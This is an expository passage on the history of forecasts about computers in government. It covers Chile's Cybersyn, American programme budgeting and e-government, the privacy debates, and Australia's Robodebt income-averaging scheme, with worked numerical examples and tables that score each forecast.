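In his plan of November 1971, Beer promised a preliminary system that would "begin to help in the task of actual decision-making" by 1 March 1972, less than four months away. He also wrote of making Chilean industry "fully effective in one year", as quoted in *Stafford Beer 1973 Massey Lectures* (2013), a much vaguer target because he did not say how to measure effectiveness.

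Beer's plan also included a claim about structure, that factories would gain autonomy even though they would all send their figures to one computer in the capital. He based this on the human nervous system, in which the organs mostly regulate themselves and the brain intervenes only when they cannot cope. By his account, Allende insisted that the system be "decentralizing, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic". When Beer sketched the model for him and reached the top box, which he had reserved for the president, Allende said, "At last, the people." The story comes from Beer's memory, though his interpreter confirmed it to Medina.

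### Four parts and one computer

The project, soon named Cybersyn (from "cybernetic synergy"), had four parts. The first was a network of telex machines, typewriters that exchange messages over telephone lines or radio links. The state telecommunications company had 400 in storage that the previous government had bought but never installed. Beer would have preferred a small computer in every factory, but Chile had none and could not afford them. The national computer centre owned four mainframes, all in heavy demand, and offered him time on one.

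The second part was Cyberstride, a program to detect changes in the factories' figures. Consultants in London wrote a temporary version while Chilean engineers worked on a permanent one. The consultants had just settled on a statistical method when one of them telephoned Beer about a new article by two British statisticians, Harrison and Stevens. Beer read it that night, and the next day the team replaced its method with theirs.

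The third part, CHECO, was a computer simulation of the Chilean economy that ministers could use to test policies before adopting them. Beer hoped to update it daily with the latest factory figures and run it ten years ahead each time.

The fourth was the operations room, a hexagon ten metres across. Users sat in fibreglass chairs and pressed buttons in the armrests to choose from up to 1,200 slides. Beer wanted buttons large enough to thump, because he intended the room for workers' committees as well as ministers and did not want anyone to need a keyboard.

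### From a factory floor to a warning

Suppose a cement plant joins the system (the numbers in this example are invented). Engineers visit, draw a flow chart of the plant, and agree with its managers on ten or twelve figures to report each day. These might include the stock of limestone, the output of the kiln, and the share of workers absent, which Beer used as a rough measure of morale.

For the kiln, they also agree on two fixed numbers. Its *capability* is the most it could produce under present conditions, say 100 tonnes a day. Its *potentiality* is what it could produce if someone invested in it and removed the obstacles, say 125 tonnes. On a normal day it produces 90 tonnes. A clerk sends that figure to Santiago by telex, and the computer calculates three ratios:

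productivity = actual output / capability = 90/100 = 0.90

latency = capability / potentiality = 100/125 = 0.80

performance = productivity × latency = 0.72

The ratios have no units, so the same program can handle cement, textiles and refrigerators.

The next day the kiln produces only 75 tonnes, and productivity falls to 0.75. Suppose this is too low to be ordinary variation. It could be a single bad day, a lasting drop to a new level, or the start of a decline. Cyberstride used Bayesian statistics to estimate how likely each explanation was, starting from how common it is and adjusting for how well it fits the new data.

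To keep the arithmetic short, this example leaves out the decline and assumes that single bad days occur 5 per cent of the time and lasting drops begin 1 per cent of the time. Both explain one reading of 0.75 equally well, so the odds are five to one against a lasting drop, or a probability of about 17 per cent. If the kiln produces 75 tonnes again on the third day, the first explanation requires a second bad day, which has only a 5 per cent chance, whereas a lasting drop would make the reading almost certain. The odds are now four to one in favour of a lasting drop, or 80 per cent, and the program issues a warning. The real program included more possibilities and became more sensitive whenever its calculations suggested a change.

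In Beer's design, the warning at first went only to the cement works, which had agreed in advance how long it would need to correct such a fault. If the figure had not recovered within that time, the computer would alert the next level of management, and so on up to the minister. Beer thought it would be a disgrace if a warning ever got that far, because four levels of managers would have failed.

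### What the managers received

In mid-March 1972 the national computer centre transmitted the first results from the temporary program. Beer considered the deadline met, except for the operations room. Medina describes the results as a simulation of the daily routine still to come, so the program was running roughly on time but was not yet being used to make decisions.

Expanding it was harder because each series of figures needed its own settings. In May the team took a week to adjust eight series because computer time was short. By July the program was routinely processing thirty. Beer reports that about 400 enterprises were in the system by the autumn. At ten series each, they would have supplied 4,000, which would have taken nearly ten years to adjust at the May rate. Programmers later found a faster way, but Beer acknowledges that many series still lacked proper settings in October.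 His figure of 400 is probably a better measure of how many enterprises had joined the network than of how many received useful warnings.

In *Project Cybersyn*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2022) used Medina's book to assess what the system achieved. He concludes that Cyberstride was "a complete flop" at its main task of catching problems early, because too much time passed between the measurement in the factory and the computer's results. In the cement works, a warning that should have come on the third day would have arrived after the managers had found the fault themselves. Because warnings came late, busy managers had little reason to send their figures promptly, which delayed the next warnings further.

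The promise of autonomy was not kept either. When the program found a problem, the staff alerted the factory, CORFO's telex room and the project's director, Raúl Espejo, at the same time. The factory was supposed to see the message first, and this period of grace had been one of the main safeguards of its independence. In a passage that Shalizi quotes, Medina remarks that getting rid of it might have taken no more than a walk down the hall. The safeguard was only a rule, and the people who ran the system worked for the centre.

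Workers had little part in this. Beer argued that nobody was better qualified to model a plant than someone who had spent his life working in it, but visiting engineers did the modelling. He noticed that some of them condescended to the workers and did not always ask for their help, as they had been instructed to do. But he also described encouraging workshops at two large companies, where workers quickly grasped the problems of production and went to see the operations room.

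CHECO produced an experimental model of national income, inflation and foreign exchange by September 1972. Its team did not want anyone to rely on the results because the national statistics behind them were out of date. Shalizi found no mention in Medina's book of any decision-maker consulting the model. The operations room was ready on 10 January 1973, three months late. Its warning screens had to be changed by hand, and graphic designers drew every chart on its slides.

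Three days before Cybersyn's operations room was ready, the London *Observer* ran the headline "Chile Run by Computer" and reported that the government had secretly begun operating the first computer system designed to control an entire economy. A Chilean magazine followed with "Popular Unity Controls Us by Computer", referring to Allende's coalition. Beer spent 10 January in the hot room while technicians tried to fix a screen that was not animating properly.

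### The strike of October 1972

In October 1972 forty thousand truck owners went on strike against the government. They received substantial funding from the United States. They refused to carry food, fuel and raw materials, and they blocked roads. Shopkeepers and other business associations joined them.

Flores proposed a command centre in the presidential palace, supported by others for transport, industry, energy, banking, agriculture, health and supplies, all connected by Cybersyn's telex machines. Beer estimated the traffic at 2,000 messages a day. Officials used the messages to find trucks still under government control, learn which roads were open and send fuel where it was most needed. According to Beer, a senior minister said that the government would have fallen on the night of 17 October without these tools. That claim is second-hand and came from an ally, but Medina found that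 people outside the project who had used the network also thought it had helped the government survive.

No computer broke the strike, though some later accounts imply that one did. Officials did not use Cyberstride, and the operations room was unfinished. Shalizi thinks telegrams would have worked as well as telex, and that the main advantage of telex over the telephone was that it left a written record. Beer replied in effect that the cybernetics lay in the organisation, because two senior members of his team sorted the flood of messages into those that needed an instant decision and those that could go into a general picture. This was useful, but a good emergency staff with no knowledge of cybernetics might well have done the same.

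The strike ended on 2 November with a political compromise. Allende brought senior generals into his cabinet and temporarily appeased the conservatives without abandoning his programme. The telex network had given him more time and a stronger bargaining position. When truck owners struck again in August 1973, officials could again see which trucks and roads were available, but they could not stop opponents from attacking the vehicles that kept running. By mid-August twenty people had died.

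### A project cut short

The team had only twenty-two months. On 11 September 1973 the armed forces overthrew the government, and Allende died that day. The new rulers stopped the project, and one soldier stabbed each of the hand-drawn slides with a knife. The team had worked under an American financial blockade, with almost no foreign currency for equipment and leaders who were often busy keeping the government in office. Even so, it had a working telex network within about four months, whereas Glushkov had no national network eight years after Kosygin's request. Shalizi, who is no enthusiast, calls the achievement "remarkable enough to need no exaggeration".

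These circumstances excuse some of the failures better than others. More computers, connected directly to the telex lines, would probably have sped up the warnings. With more money, the team could have connected the screens in the operations room to a computer. But faster equipment would not have restored the factories' autonomy, since the centre would also have learned of their troubles sooner.

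It also would not have stopped managers from distorting the figures, a problem that Shalizi says Medina does not mention. If the managers of the cement works had persuaded the engineers that the kiln's capability was 90 tonnes rather than 100, its normal output would have scored a perfect 1.00. They would have had good reason to try this once anyone in Santiago began to judge them by the score.

The coup ended Cybersyn before it was finished, so nobody can know whether it would have raised production, and its end is not evidence that the software was faulty. Shalizi's best guess is that it would have become an early "dashboard", a display of performance figures with alerts. That could have been useful, but it would not have replaced the market, which Lange had described as a slow computing device. When Cyberstride reported a shortage, managers and officials still had to find another supplier.

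The verdicts below cover only the period before the coup.

| Forecast | Kind | Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, 1971: a network can link factories throughout Chile to one computer centre within four months | Capacity | Factories can send figures by telex by March 1972 | Came true |
| Beer, 1971: the system will begin to help with real decisions by 1 March 1972 | Schedule | Officials use it to make a decision | Came true late: in October 1972, through the telex alone |
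| Beer: Chilean industry will be fully effective in one year | Schedule | None given | Cannot be scored |
| Beer, 1971: factories and workers will gain autonomy | Structure | Factories get warnings first, and workers choose what to measure | Did not come true |
| Beer: expert information will guide policy in place of bureaucratic politics | Judgement | Ministers regularly decide from the system's results | Did not come true |
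| Chilean opposition, 1973: the system will lead to more government control and abuse | Structure, from alarmists | Officials use it to watch or punish people | Did not come true |

### Flores and Beer disagree

The strike changed both men's minds, in opposite directions. Flores still thought Cybersyn was useful, but he came to see that it could not deal with runaway inflation, the lack of foreign credit, falling copper prices, hoarding or the threat of violence. He became minister of economics in November 1972 and sharply reduced his involvement in the project.

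Beer concluded that cybernetics should do more. In December he proposed extending it from production to distribution and consumption, partly through the neighbourhood committees that had formed to supply food. He had also designed a dial that people could turn while watching a political broadcast to show how content they were, with the total displayed in the studio for everyone to see. He tested the system on a lecturer, with about fifteen friends from the project sharing ten dials. They soon learned to rig it, and plotted to confuse the lecturer by switching between approval and disapproval. Beer still hoped someone would run further experiments.

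By April 1973 he was less hopeful about the government. In an internal paper he wrote that the project had met its technical objectives and might yet improve management. He considered its value to the people ambiguous because officials were adopting the parts they liked and ignoring the rest. Tools used in that way, he warned, "could become instruments of oppression". He judged the project a failure if its aim had been to create a new system of government. He was too generous about the technical side, given how late the warnings came, but few forecasters have judged their own work so harshly while it was still under way.

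Flores understood better than Beer what threatened Chile. None of Beer's proposals could have raised the price of copper or kept the army loyal. But Beer had a point about the strike, because ministers who had politely supported the project for a year understood the value of current information only once they had to depend on it. A few days before the coup, Allende asked for the operations room to be moved into the presidential palace. Medina says Allende's reason is unclear, but Shalizi concludes from her book that Allende wanted to be closer to the centre of the telex network.

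## Computers in American government, from the 1950s to e-government

American officials had the computers that Glushkov and Beer lacked, so a shortage of machines is unlikely to explain any failed forecast about computers in American government. *Information Technology and Administrative Reform* (Kraemer and King, 2003) reports that by the mid to late 1980s, federal agencies owned more than 20,000 mainframes and minicomputers, as well as 200,000 of the new microcomputers. *Computing and Public Organizations* (Kraemer and Dedrick, 1997) puts federal spending on computing at $25 billion in 1993, two and a half times the 1983 figure.

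### The vanishing middle manager

In 1958 the management scholars Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler published "Management in the 1980's" in the *Harvard Business Review*. Much of a middle manager's work was to collect figures from below, summarise them for the top, and send instructions back down. Leavitt and Whisler expected computers and mathematical methods to take over much of this. Top managers could then run a large organisation more directly, decisions would move back to the centre, and the middle ranks would shrink, making the organisation's shape less like a pyramid and more like an hourglass.

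Other forecasters went further. The management writer Peter Drucker recalled experts who said that middle management would disappear by 1980. He wrote in *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization* that "very few predictions have been disproven so fast and so completely," because middle management began a twenty-year boom just as the experts were announcing its end.

Drucker was right about those twenty years, but large companies then began to cut jobs. *Middle Management Downsizing*, a 1997 article by Alain Pinsonneault and Kenneth Kraemer, notes that nearly all of the thousand largest American firms claimed to have downsized since the early 1980s. Many people credited computers, although earlier research had found that computers increased the number of middle managers.

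The two findings are compatible if the result depends on who controls the computers. Kraemer and King report that when middle managers in government decided how to use computers, they tended to add to their own numbers, but when top managers decided, they tended to cut middle managers, especially if money was short.

Contrary to the forecast, the number of middle managers in the federal government grew substantially under Presidents Reagan and Bush and stood at 161,000 in 1993, according to *The Changing Shape of Government* (Light, 1999). Companies came closer to the hourglass, but Kraemer and King conclude that they became leaner at every level rather than taking that shape. *What's the Future of Middle Management?* (Gavett and Sawhney, 2025) reports that the proportion of middle managers in the American workforce as a whole has risen. The forecast has nevertheless returned with AI. *Middle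 Management is Being Rewritten, Not Removed* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2025) cites a prediction by the consultancy Gartner that by 2026 one company in five would use AI to eliminate more than half of its middle-management jobs.

### Programme budgeting, 1965 to 1971

On 25 August 1965 President Lyndon Johnson told his cabinet that every department would adopt a planning-programming-budgeting system. A traditional budget lists what an agency buys, such as salaries, rent and supplies. Under the new system, departments would start from national goals, compare ways of reaching each one, and project the costs several years ahead. In *Statement by the President to Cabinet Members and Agency Heads*, Johnson (1965) promised "sounder judgment through more accurate information" and decision-making as modern as the country's space equipment.

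He also warned that "no system, no matter how refined, can make decisions for you," a warning that later accounts of technocratic folly tend to omit. So he was predicting only that officials and politicians, who would still make the decisions, would make better ones.

The model was the system the Defense Department had introduced in 1961. Defense had several hundred analysts and could draw on more than ten years of development work by contractors, while the other departments had less than six months to prepare. *Performance Budgeting* (1997), a history by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), gives the timetable. Instructions went out on 12 October 1965. Agencies had ten days to name a responsible official, another twenty to choose their broad categories of spending, and until 1 February 1966 to finish the whole structure. An education agency, for example, might have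 secondary education as a category, vocational courses as a subcategory, and teachers and books as elements within it.

On paper, the agencies almost kept to the schedule. *PPBS comes to Washington* (Held, 1966) reports that all departments and most agencies used the system in the spending plans they submitted in May 1966. But in November Johnson complained that too many agencies had been slow to set up the system and that top managers were not using it to make decisions.

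One reason was that the old budget continued alongside the new one. Congress still voted money by the traditional accounts, so agencies had to prepare their figures twice and then write a "crosswalk" to reconcile the two versions. Harry Havens, who had worked at the budget bureau in those years, recalls in *Looking Back at PPBS* (1977) that the staff who prepared the ordinary budget were often left out of the new work, with a hint that they should "stick to counting beans". He thought the analysts had lost the help of the people who best understood how the government really divided up its money.

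Another reason was that analysis could not settle the largest choices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $10 million spent on vaccination prevents 2,000 illnesses, and the same sum spent on schools keeps 500 pupils from dropping out. An analyst can look for a cheaper vaccination programme or a better way to keep pupils in school. But to choose between the two programmes, someone has to judge whether keeping one pupil in school matters more than preventing four illnesses, which cost data cannot determine. Some agencies made the same point about health and education at the time, and others said that systems analysis could not decide foreign policy.

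Members of Congress had a more practical objection: they could not see the documents. The executive branch had designed the system without them, although they controlled the money. The government dropped the system in 1971, after creating almost 900 posts for it and training more than 4,500 staff. President Richard Nixon replaced it with management by objectives and asked agencies for measurable goals. The goals they first proposed included "the abolition of crime in society".

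Havens argued that programme budgeting had changed form rather than died. He said budget officials had learned to ask routinely for costs, benefits and alternatives, and did so more effectively once this was no longer a separate exercise. He was defending a cause he had worked for, but GAO also credits the system with more and better evaluation of federal programmes, and the Defense Department was still using it in 1997. Even so, GAO reports a consensus that neither this reform nor three others between 1950 and 1977 shifted the focus of federal budgeting from items of spending to results.

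Havens also described an extreme version of the forecast, in which a computer would replace human judgement and "automatically spit out" the best division of public money. He insisted that very few people had expected this, though he conceded that some early advocates had given that impression. It would therefore be unfair to judge Johnson by it. Havens thought that sponsors of a useful idea have to oversell it to win acceptance, and that critics then condemn it for failing to do what no sensible person should have expected.

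### Models of whole cities

City planners had similar hopes in the 1960s, when engineers and economists were building computer models of entire cities to predict how a new motorway or housing programme would affect homes, jobs and traffic years later. Ira Lowry's 1964 model of Pittsburgh, one of the simplest and most influential, began with the factories and other employers whose location did not depend on local customers. It placed their workers' homes within travelling distance, added shops to serve those households, found homes for the shop workers, and repeated the process until the numbers barely changed.

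An example, again with invented figures, shows both the appeal and the danger. Suppose a town has 1,000 factory jobs, each job supports a household of 2.5 people, and each person creates 0.2 of a job in shops and services. Each job then creates another half a job, so the model adds 500 jobs, then 250, then 125, and so on, for a total of 2,000. If the true figure is 0.24 jobs per person, each job creates another 0.6, and the total is 2,500. An error of 0.04 in one number would leave 500 jobs, and the homes those workers would need, out of the plan. Real models had many such numbers, often taken from poor data.

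In 1973 the planner Douglass Lee published "Requiem for Large-Scale Models", which listed seven sins of the models. Their builders tried to reproduce too complicated a system and to serve too many purposes at once. The models needed enormous amounts of data, yet their results were too coarse to help with the decisions planners faced. The equations often behaved differently from the theory behind them, and the interactions among the models' parts grew too complicated for anyone to follow. The models were also expensive, and the computer's methods of calculation introduced further errors. Lee concluded that the models had achieved none of the goals their builders had set, and saw little reason to expect better.

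Lee's verdict on the 1960s holds up well, but his forecast was too pessimistic. By the 1980s, planning agencies in several American metropolitan areas were using computer models of land use, mostly to prepare long-range transport plans. Cheaper computers had weakened his objections about cost and calculation. But they did not improve the data or show whether the equations were right, so the old goal of using one model to guide all of a city's policies remained out of reach.

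### Who gains from a government computer

The best evidence on what computers did inside American government comes from Kenneth Kraemer and John King, who studied the subject for decades with colleagues at the University of California, Irvine. In a 2003 paper, they review some thirty-five years of research and test what they call the reform hypothesis, the belief that information technology will by itself fundamentally change public administration. They divide this belief into four propositions and compare each with the evidence.

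| Proposition | What Kraemer and King found |
|---|---|
| Computers can reform administrations and their relations with the outside world | They help only where people already expect reform, and they do not cause it |
| Computers can change how organisations are structured | They bring little change and tend to reinforce the existing structure |
| Properly used, computers benefit administrators, staff and citizens alike | The main gains go to functions that the dominant political and administrative groups favour |
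| Governments miss many benefits because managers do not understand the technology | Managers understand it well where their own interests are concerned |

Their example for the first proposition is a federal attempt in the 1970s to coordinate local social services. Public and private agencies in large cities were to share information about clients, needs and resources through common computer systems. The sponsors hoped this would lead to shared budgets and perhaps mergers, which earlier reforms had failed to achieve. Local agencies saw no benefit for themselves, and the systems ended when the reform did, despite huge investments.

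Central accounting went better. Computer systems often forced reluctant finance directors and department heads to reveal long-standing practices that fell short of professional standards. But reformers had been demanding central accounts since the early twentieth century, and elected officials already wanted them, so the computer helped them carry out a reform they had already agreed on.

The second finding is the core of the *reinforcement thesis*, which holds that computers in government mostly strengthen those who already control them. American cities are an unusually good test because they have different forms of government but buy similar machines. Computers strengthened the manager in cities where the council hires a professional to run the administration, and the mayor in cities where a powerful elected mayor was in charge. They strengthened individual commissioners under the commission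 form, in which each elected commissioner runs a group of departments. If the technology favoured central control, commissioners should have lost power to the centre.

Many people expected the microcomputer to change this by putting data and expertise on every desk. Kraemer and King reply that decentralised governments had spread their mainframes among departments before microcomputers existed. When microcomputers arrived, staff used them mainly for typing and other local tasks, or as terminals for the central machines that did the large-scale work.

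Top managers and the people who report to them choose the computer systems, and they choose ones that suit them. They want better information, more control over resources, and figures to justify their decisions to superiors and clients. They also want something visible to show for their efforts, and computers make an office look modern and rational. These aims need not harm the organisation, but they give a manager little reason to buy a system that would eliminate the manager's own position.

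A computerised finance system helps the head of a department by providing an accurate running balance. It also lets the head's superiors see every purchase and cancel the money for all vacant posts at once. The system strengthens the hierarchy by giving managers at each level more power over the level below.

A survey of 1,846 computer users in forty-six American cities also supports this account. City officials had argued for years over whether one central unit or the separate departments should run the computers, and both sides said they were concerned about the quality of service. But Kraemer and Dedrick report that users rated the two arrangements almost identically. The researchers who ran the survey suggested that the officials were really arguing about power.

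Kraemer and King accept that computers raise productivity, and find that in government the gains come mainly from structured, repetitive tasks. Computers send bills, record payments, pay suppliers and employees, keep public records and help staff to answer enquiries. The claims about capacity came true for these tasks. Kraemer and King find few systems designed for poor, homeless, elderly or disabled people.

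A weakness of the thesis is that almost any outcome can be made to fit it. Santa Monica, California, gave residents electronic mail and public discussion through computers in their homes and in public places. This let ordinary citizens take part, which seems to contradict the thesis, but Kraemer and King count it in favour because Santa Monica was already a liberal city that encouraged participation. They may be right, but a fair test needs a result that would count against the thesis, such as a system that moved power away from the people who chose the system, with the change lasting some years.

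Their evidence is also limited, because it is mostly American and much of it predates the internet. They complain that careful research on the effects of government computing almost stopped after the 1980s. Most of the later studies support their conclusions. Jane Fountain expected the internet to overwhelm resistance and bring rapid change when she began her research on federal agencies, but she concluded that even the most innovative uses left the "deep structure of political relationships intact". A study of four Swedish municipalities found that online consultation helped politicians more than citizens, because the politicians set the agenda.

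*Transforming E-Government Knowledge through Public Management Research* (2009), a journal editorial, raises two further objections. The first is that the thesis describes the top of an organisation, while the deepest changes may be happening among the people who use the systems every day. The second is that large effects may take decades to appear. This second objection has some force, because Drucker declared the forecast about middle managers dead shortly before companies began cutting them. But American government had been using computers for fifty years by 2003, so large effects had already had decades to appear.

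Companies such as Dell and Amazon show that computers can help transform a whole industry. Kraemer and King point out that the change came from newcomers, which took customers from older firms until those firms copied them or shrank. No newcomer can take over the work of a tax office that way, so its managers face much less pressure to rebuild it around a new technology.

### Reinventing government

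In September 1993, six months before his speech in Buenos Aires, Al Gore published the National Performance Review, a plan to remake the federal government. It promised an administration that "works better and costs less". It was one of the first documents to use the phrase "electronic government", and it warned officials against simply automating what they already did. It is easier to score than most of Gore's forecasts because it gave numbers. It said the government would cut 252,000 jobs and save $108 billion over five years, with about $5 billion of the savings coming from information technology.

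Congress raised the target for job cuts, and the government removed 272,900 positions by Light's count. The number of middle managers fell from 161,000 to 126,000 between 1993 and 1998, about thirty-five years after Leavitt and Whisler published their forecast.

However, computers probably explain only a small part of this. The government cut jobs mainly by not replacing people who left, and it paid others up to $25,000 to go. Light thinks it "stretches credulity" that nearly 300,000 junior jobs suddenly became obsolete in 1993. Some agencies also kept managers but changed their titles. At one NASA centre in Alabama, new titles accounted for 41 per cent of the reduction in supervisors. The Social Security Administration abolished nearly 2,800 supervisory titles and created 1,900 others, including 500 "team leaders". Some of the remaining work may have gone to contractors, but nobody kept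 reliable figures.

Meanwhile the government's senior hierarchy grew. Departments added a net sixteen kinds of senior title between 1993 and 1998, including "deputy to the deputy secretary". Cabinet departments had seventeen layers of senior posts when John F. Kennedy took office in 1961 and seventy-one when Donald Trump did in 2017, according to Light's *People On People On People*. Brookings' *Federal bloat is at a 60-year high* gives eighty-three for 2020. Computers did not cause this growth, but it continued despite sixty years of faster communication.

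The savings are much harder to confirm. By 1999 the review's staff claimed about $137 billion, well above the target. Congress's auditors checked a sample of the claims that year and could not attribute all of the savings to the review. Some agencies had already been planning cuts, and the military was shrinking after the Cold War.

Government websites spread quickly but did little at first. By about 2000, four-fifths of American cities and counties had a website, but only about 2 per cent let people use it to pay a tax, a bill or a parking ticket, according to surveys that Kraemer and King cite. Shaun Goldfinch offers one explanation for the gap between promise and delivery, which Homburg summarises in *ICT, e-government and e-governance*. Officials idolise technology, engineers enjoy it for its own sake, sales staff need to sell it, and managers and consultants follow fashion. Each group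 encourages the others, and none has much reason to ask whether the system will work.

### A target met five years late

In 1998 Congress set the Internal Revenue Service a goal of receiving at least 80 per cent of tax returns electronically by 2007. The record on this promise is unusually clear because the law specified a share and a date, and the agency published the results every year.

| Year | Individual returns filed electronically, approximate share |
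|---|---|
| 1998 | 20% |
| 2001 | 31% |
| 2003 | 40% |
| 2005 | 51% |
| 2007 | 57% |
| 2010 | 70% |
| 2012 | 81% |

In 2007 the Service was still more than twenty points short of 80 per cent. It reached that level for individual returns in 2012, and business returns took longer. Part of the final rise came from a 2009 law requiring most paid tax preparers to file electronically, which the Service phased in from 2011. The law probably made less difference than its timing suggests, because the share had been growing by about four points a year since 1998 and at that rate would have reached 80 per cent in 2012 or 2013 anyway.

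Filing a tax return is the kind of task where Kraemer and King found gains. Millions of people send the same kinds of information in the same format every year, and a computer can check the arithmetic on arrival. Taxpayers got faster refunds, and the Service no longer had to pay clerks to type in paper forms. Reaching the goal did not require anyone to give up power. Electronic filing missed its 2007 deadline but succeeded within the next five years, so it would have been a mistake to declare it a failure in 2007.

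Most government computer projects do not have such a clear record, so it is hard to say how many fail. The most quoted figures come from Richard Heeks of the University of Manchester, who estimated in 2003 that 35 per cent of e-government projects in developing and transitional countries were total failures, 50 per cent were partial failures and 15 per cent were successes. He counted a project as a total failure if nobody ever put the system into use or its users abandoned it at once, and as a partial failure if it missed major goals or had serious unwanted effects.

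These figures are estimates, though people often quote them as measurements. Heeks worked from earlier surveys and about forty case reports, not a random sample of projects, and someone had to judge each case. Even if the forty had been a random sample, 15 per cent would mean only six successes, and the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 7 to 29 per cent. The figures also depend on his categories. Electronic tax filing in 2007 had missed its main goal, so by his definition it might have counted as a partial failure. The figures are reasonable evidence that full success was uncommon in those countries at that time, but they do not give a base rate for American agencies or for software that decides individual cases.

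### A file on every citizen

The best-known pessimistic forecast about American government computers began with a request from social scientists. Each agency kept its own records on tape and punched cards, and researchers could rarely combine them. In 1965 a committee under the Yale economist Richard Ruggles proposed a federal data centre, soon known as the National Data Center, to preserve statistics from many agencies and make them available for research.

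Critics saw that the centre could also assemble a file on any individual, because combining statistics about the same people required some way to tell which records belonged to whom. In July 1966 Cornelius Gallagher, a congressman from New Jersey, held hearings on the computer and the invasion of privacy. Witnesses warned that the centre would give the government a dossier on every citizen, from school marks to tax returns. The planners said they wanted statistics, not dossiers, but they had no detailed plan to keep the two apart. The proposal had failed by the end of the decade.

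The engineer Paul Baran, whose ideas about communication networks later helped to shape the internet, gave the hearings a more perceptive warning. He thought it mattered little whether the records were kept in one building. Government agencies and companies were already computerising their separate records, and once communication lines connected those systems, the effect would be the same.

Congress regulated the separate systems through the Privacy Act of 1974. Agencies had to announce what files they kept on people, let people see and correct their own records, and obtain written consent before passing a record on. The widest exception let agencies share records without consent for any "routine use" compatible with the purpose for which they had collected the information. In 1977 the federal health and welfare department compared welfare rolls with the government's payroll to look for employees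 claiming benefits improperly. Such comparisons became so common that Congress passed a law in 1988 to regulate them.

The argument returned in March 2025, when President Trump, citing waste and fraud, ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with each other. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which he had created to cut spending, sought access to Social Security records on almost everyone in the country. Unions sued under the Privacy Act and won in the lower courts, but in June the Supreme Court allowed the access while the case continued. The Internal Revenue Service agreed in April to give immigration officers the addresses of people they were looking for, but a federal judge blocked the arrangement in November. In January 2026 the Justice Department told a court that DOGE team members had shared Social Security data through an outside server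 that the Social Security Administration had not approved.

The table scores these forecasts along with the earlier ones. Where a forecaster gave no date, it again allows fifteen years.

| Forecast | Kind | Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leavitt and Whisler, 1958: middle management will shrink by the late 1980s | Structure and schedule | Federal agencies employ far fewer middle managers by 1990 | Did not come true in government, where numbers grew in the 1980s |
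| Johnson, 1965: programme budgeting will lead to sounder decisions | Judgement | Evidence about results regularly decides how much programmes receive | Did not come true, though some of the analysis survived |
| Model builders, 1960s: a computer model can guide a city's policies | Judgement | City governments regularly choose policies from a model's results | Did not come true |
| Critics, 1966: a National Data Center will create a file on every citizen | Structure, from alarmists | The centre holds such files | No verdict possible: the government never built it |
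| Baran, 1966: separate systems will link up and do the same work | Capacity, from an alarmist | Agencies compare records on the same people by 1981 | Came true |
| National Performance Review, 1993: 252,000 fewer federal jobs | Schedule | Federal employment falls by that number within about five years | Came true, mostly without the help of computers |
| National Performance Review, 1993: savings of $108 billion | Schedule | Auditors can trace the savings to the review | No verdict possible: the auditors could not separate them from other cuts |
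| Congress, 1998: 80 per cent of tax returns filed electronically by 2007 | Schedule | The tax authority's yearly figures | Came true late: in 2012, for individual returns |

The data centre's critics deserve more credit than their row suggests. A warning that persuades people to avoid a danger looks like a false alarm, because the danger never appears. The 1966 hearings helped stop the centre, and the public concern behind them helped lead to the Privacy Act. But the critics had focused on one proposed institution, as later critics of China focused on a single score, and only Baran's warning remained useful after the proposal was gone.

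## Automated welfare decisions and their promised savings

In 1977, the American health and welfare department compared two sets of records. A comparison like this shows only that the records disagree, and someone still has to find out why. In the 2010s, Australia and Michigan tried to save money by skipping most of that investigation. They used *automated decisions*, in which software rules on a person's case, such as whether they qualify for a benefit or owe a debt, without an official deciding it.

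The Australian scheme, now known as Robodebt, is the better documented of the two because a public inquiry that could compel evidence, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), examined it from the first proposal to the last refund. The law blog barnoldlaw reprinted most of the inquiry's overview in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

### A forecast that kept growing

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services, while employers reported each worker's pay to the tax office, often as one figure for the year. The department had long compared the two sets of figures. Its officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files each year. If a recipient could not explain a difference, the officers required the employer to supply more detailed pay records.

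In early 2015 officials proposed to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three past financial years, mostly online and with as little staff work as possible. They expected to save A$1.1 billion before costs, an average of about A$1,270 per discrepancy, including any with an innocent explanation.

The plan became the largest part of a package in the May 2015 budget. In *Part 2*, a chapter of the budget papers, the Australian Government promised savings of A$1.7 billion over five years. The chapter's yearly figures show about A$1.9 billion less spending on social services and about A$240 million in costs, so the government expected to save about eight dollars for every dollar it spent.

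In December 2015 the government added more recent years and, according to Information Age, another A$1.3 billion in expected savings. A year later it announced a further A$2.1 billion from data matching and related measures, according to ACOSS's *Summary of new major MYEFO 2016-17 measures affecting low income households* (2016). The Canberra Times put the total forecast at A$3.7 billion, later raised to A$4 billion over four years. These figures overlap, so they can't be added together. The department opened the online system to the public in September 2016 without properly evaluating its pilots.

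### Thirteen fortnights of work

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit, correctly reporting no earnings. The employer tells the tax office that the person earned A$26,000 that year. The program divides this by 26 and gets A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 when the person earned nothing.

To turn this into a debt, suppose also that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, that the first A$100 of earnings makes no difference, and that each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents. (The real rates were different and changed over time.)

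| Per fortnight | Fortnights 1 to 13 | Fortnights 14 to 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit paid | None | A$600 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit allowed after averaging | None claimed | A$150 |
| Supposed overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Thirteen overpayments of A$450 make A$5,850, and the department automatically added a 10 per cent penalty, so the person receives a demand for A$6,435 when they owe nothing. The annual total and the division were correct, and the recipient had reported truthfully every fortnight. But the law based payments on earnings in each fortnight, so that help would arrive when earnings stopped, and an annual total doesn't show what someone earned in a given fortnight.

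Averaging works for people whose pay never changes, but the department's own data showed that only 7 per cent of recipients had stable fortnightly earnings (University of Sydney, 2023). Averaging would also have worked in this example if the employer had given the exact dates of the job, because A$26,000 over 13 fortnights is A$2,000 a fortnight, all earned before the benefit began. Employers did not have to give exact dates, and many gave the whole financial year instead.

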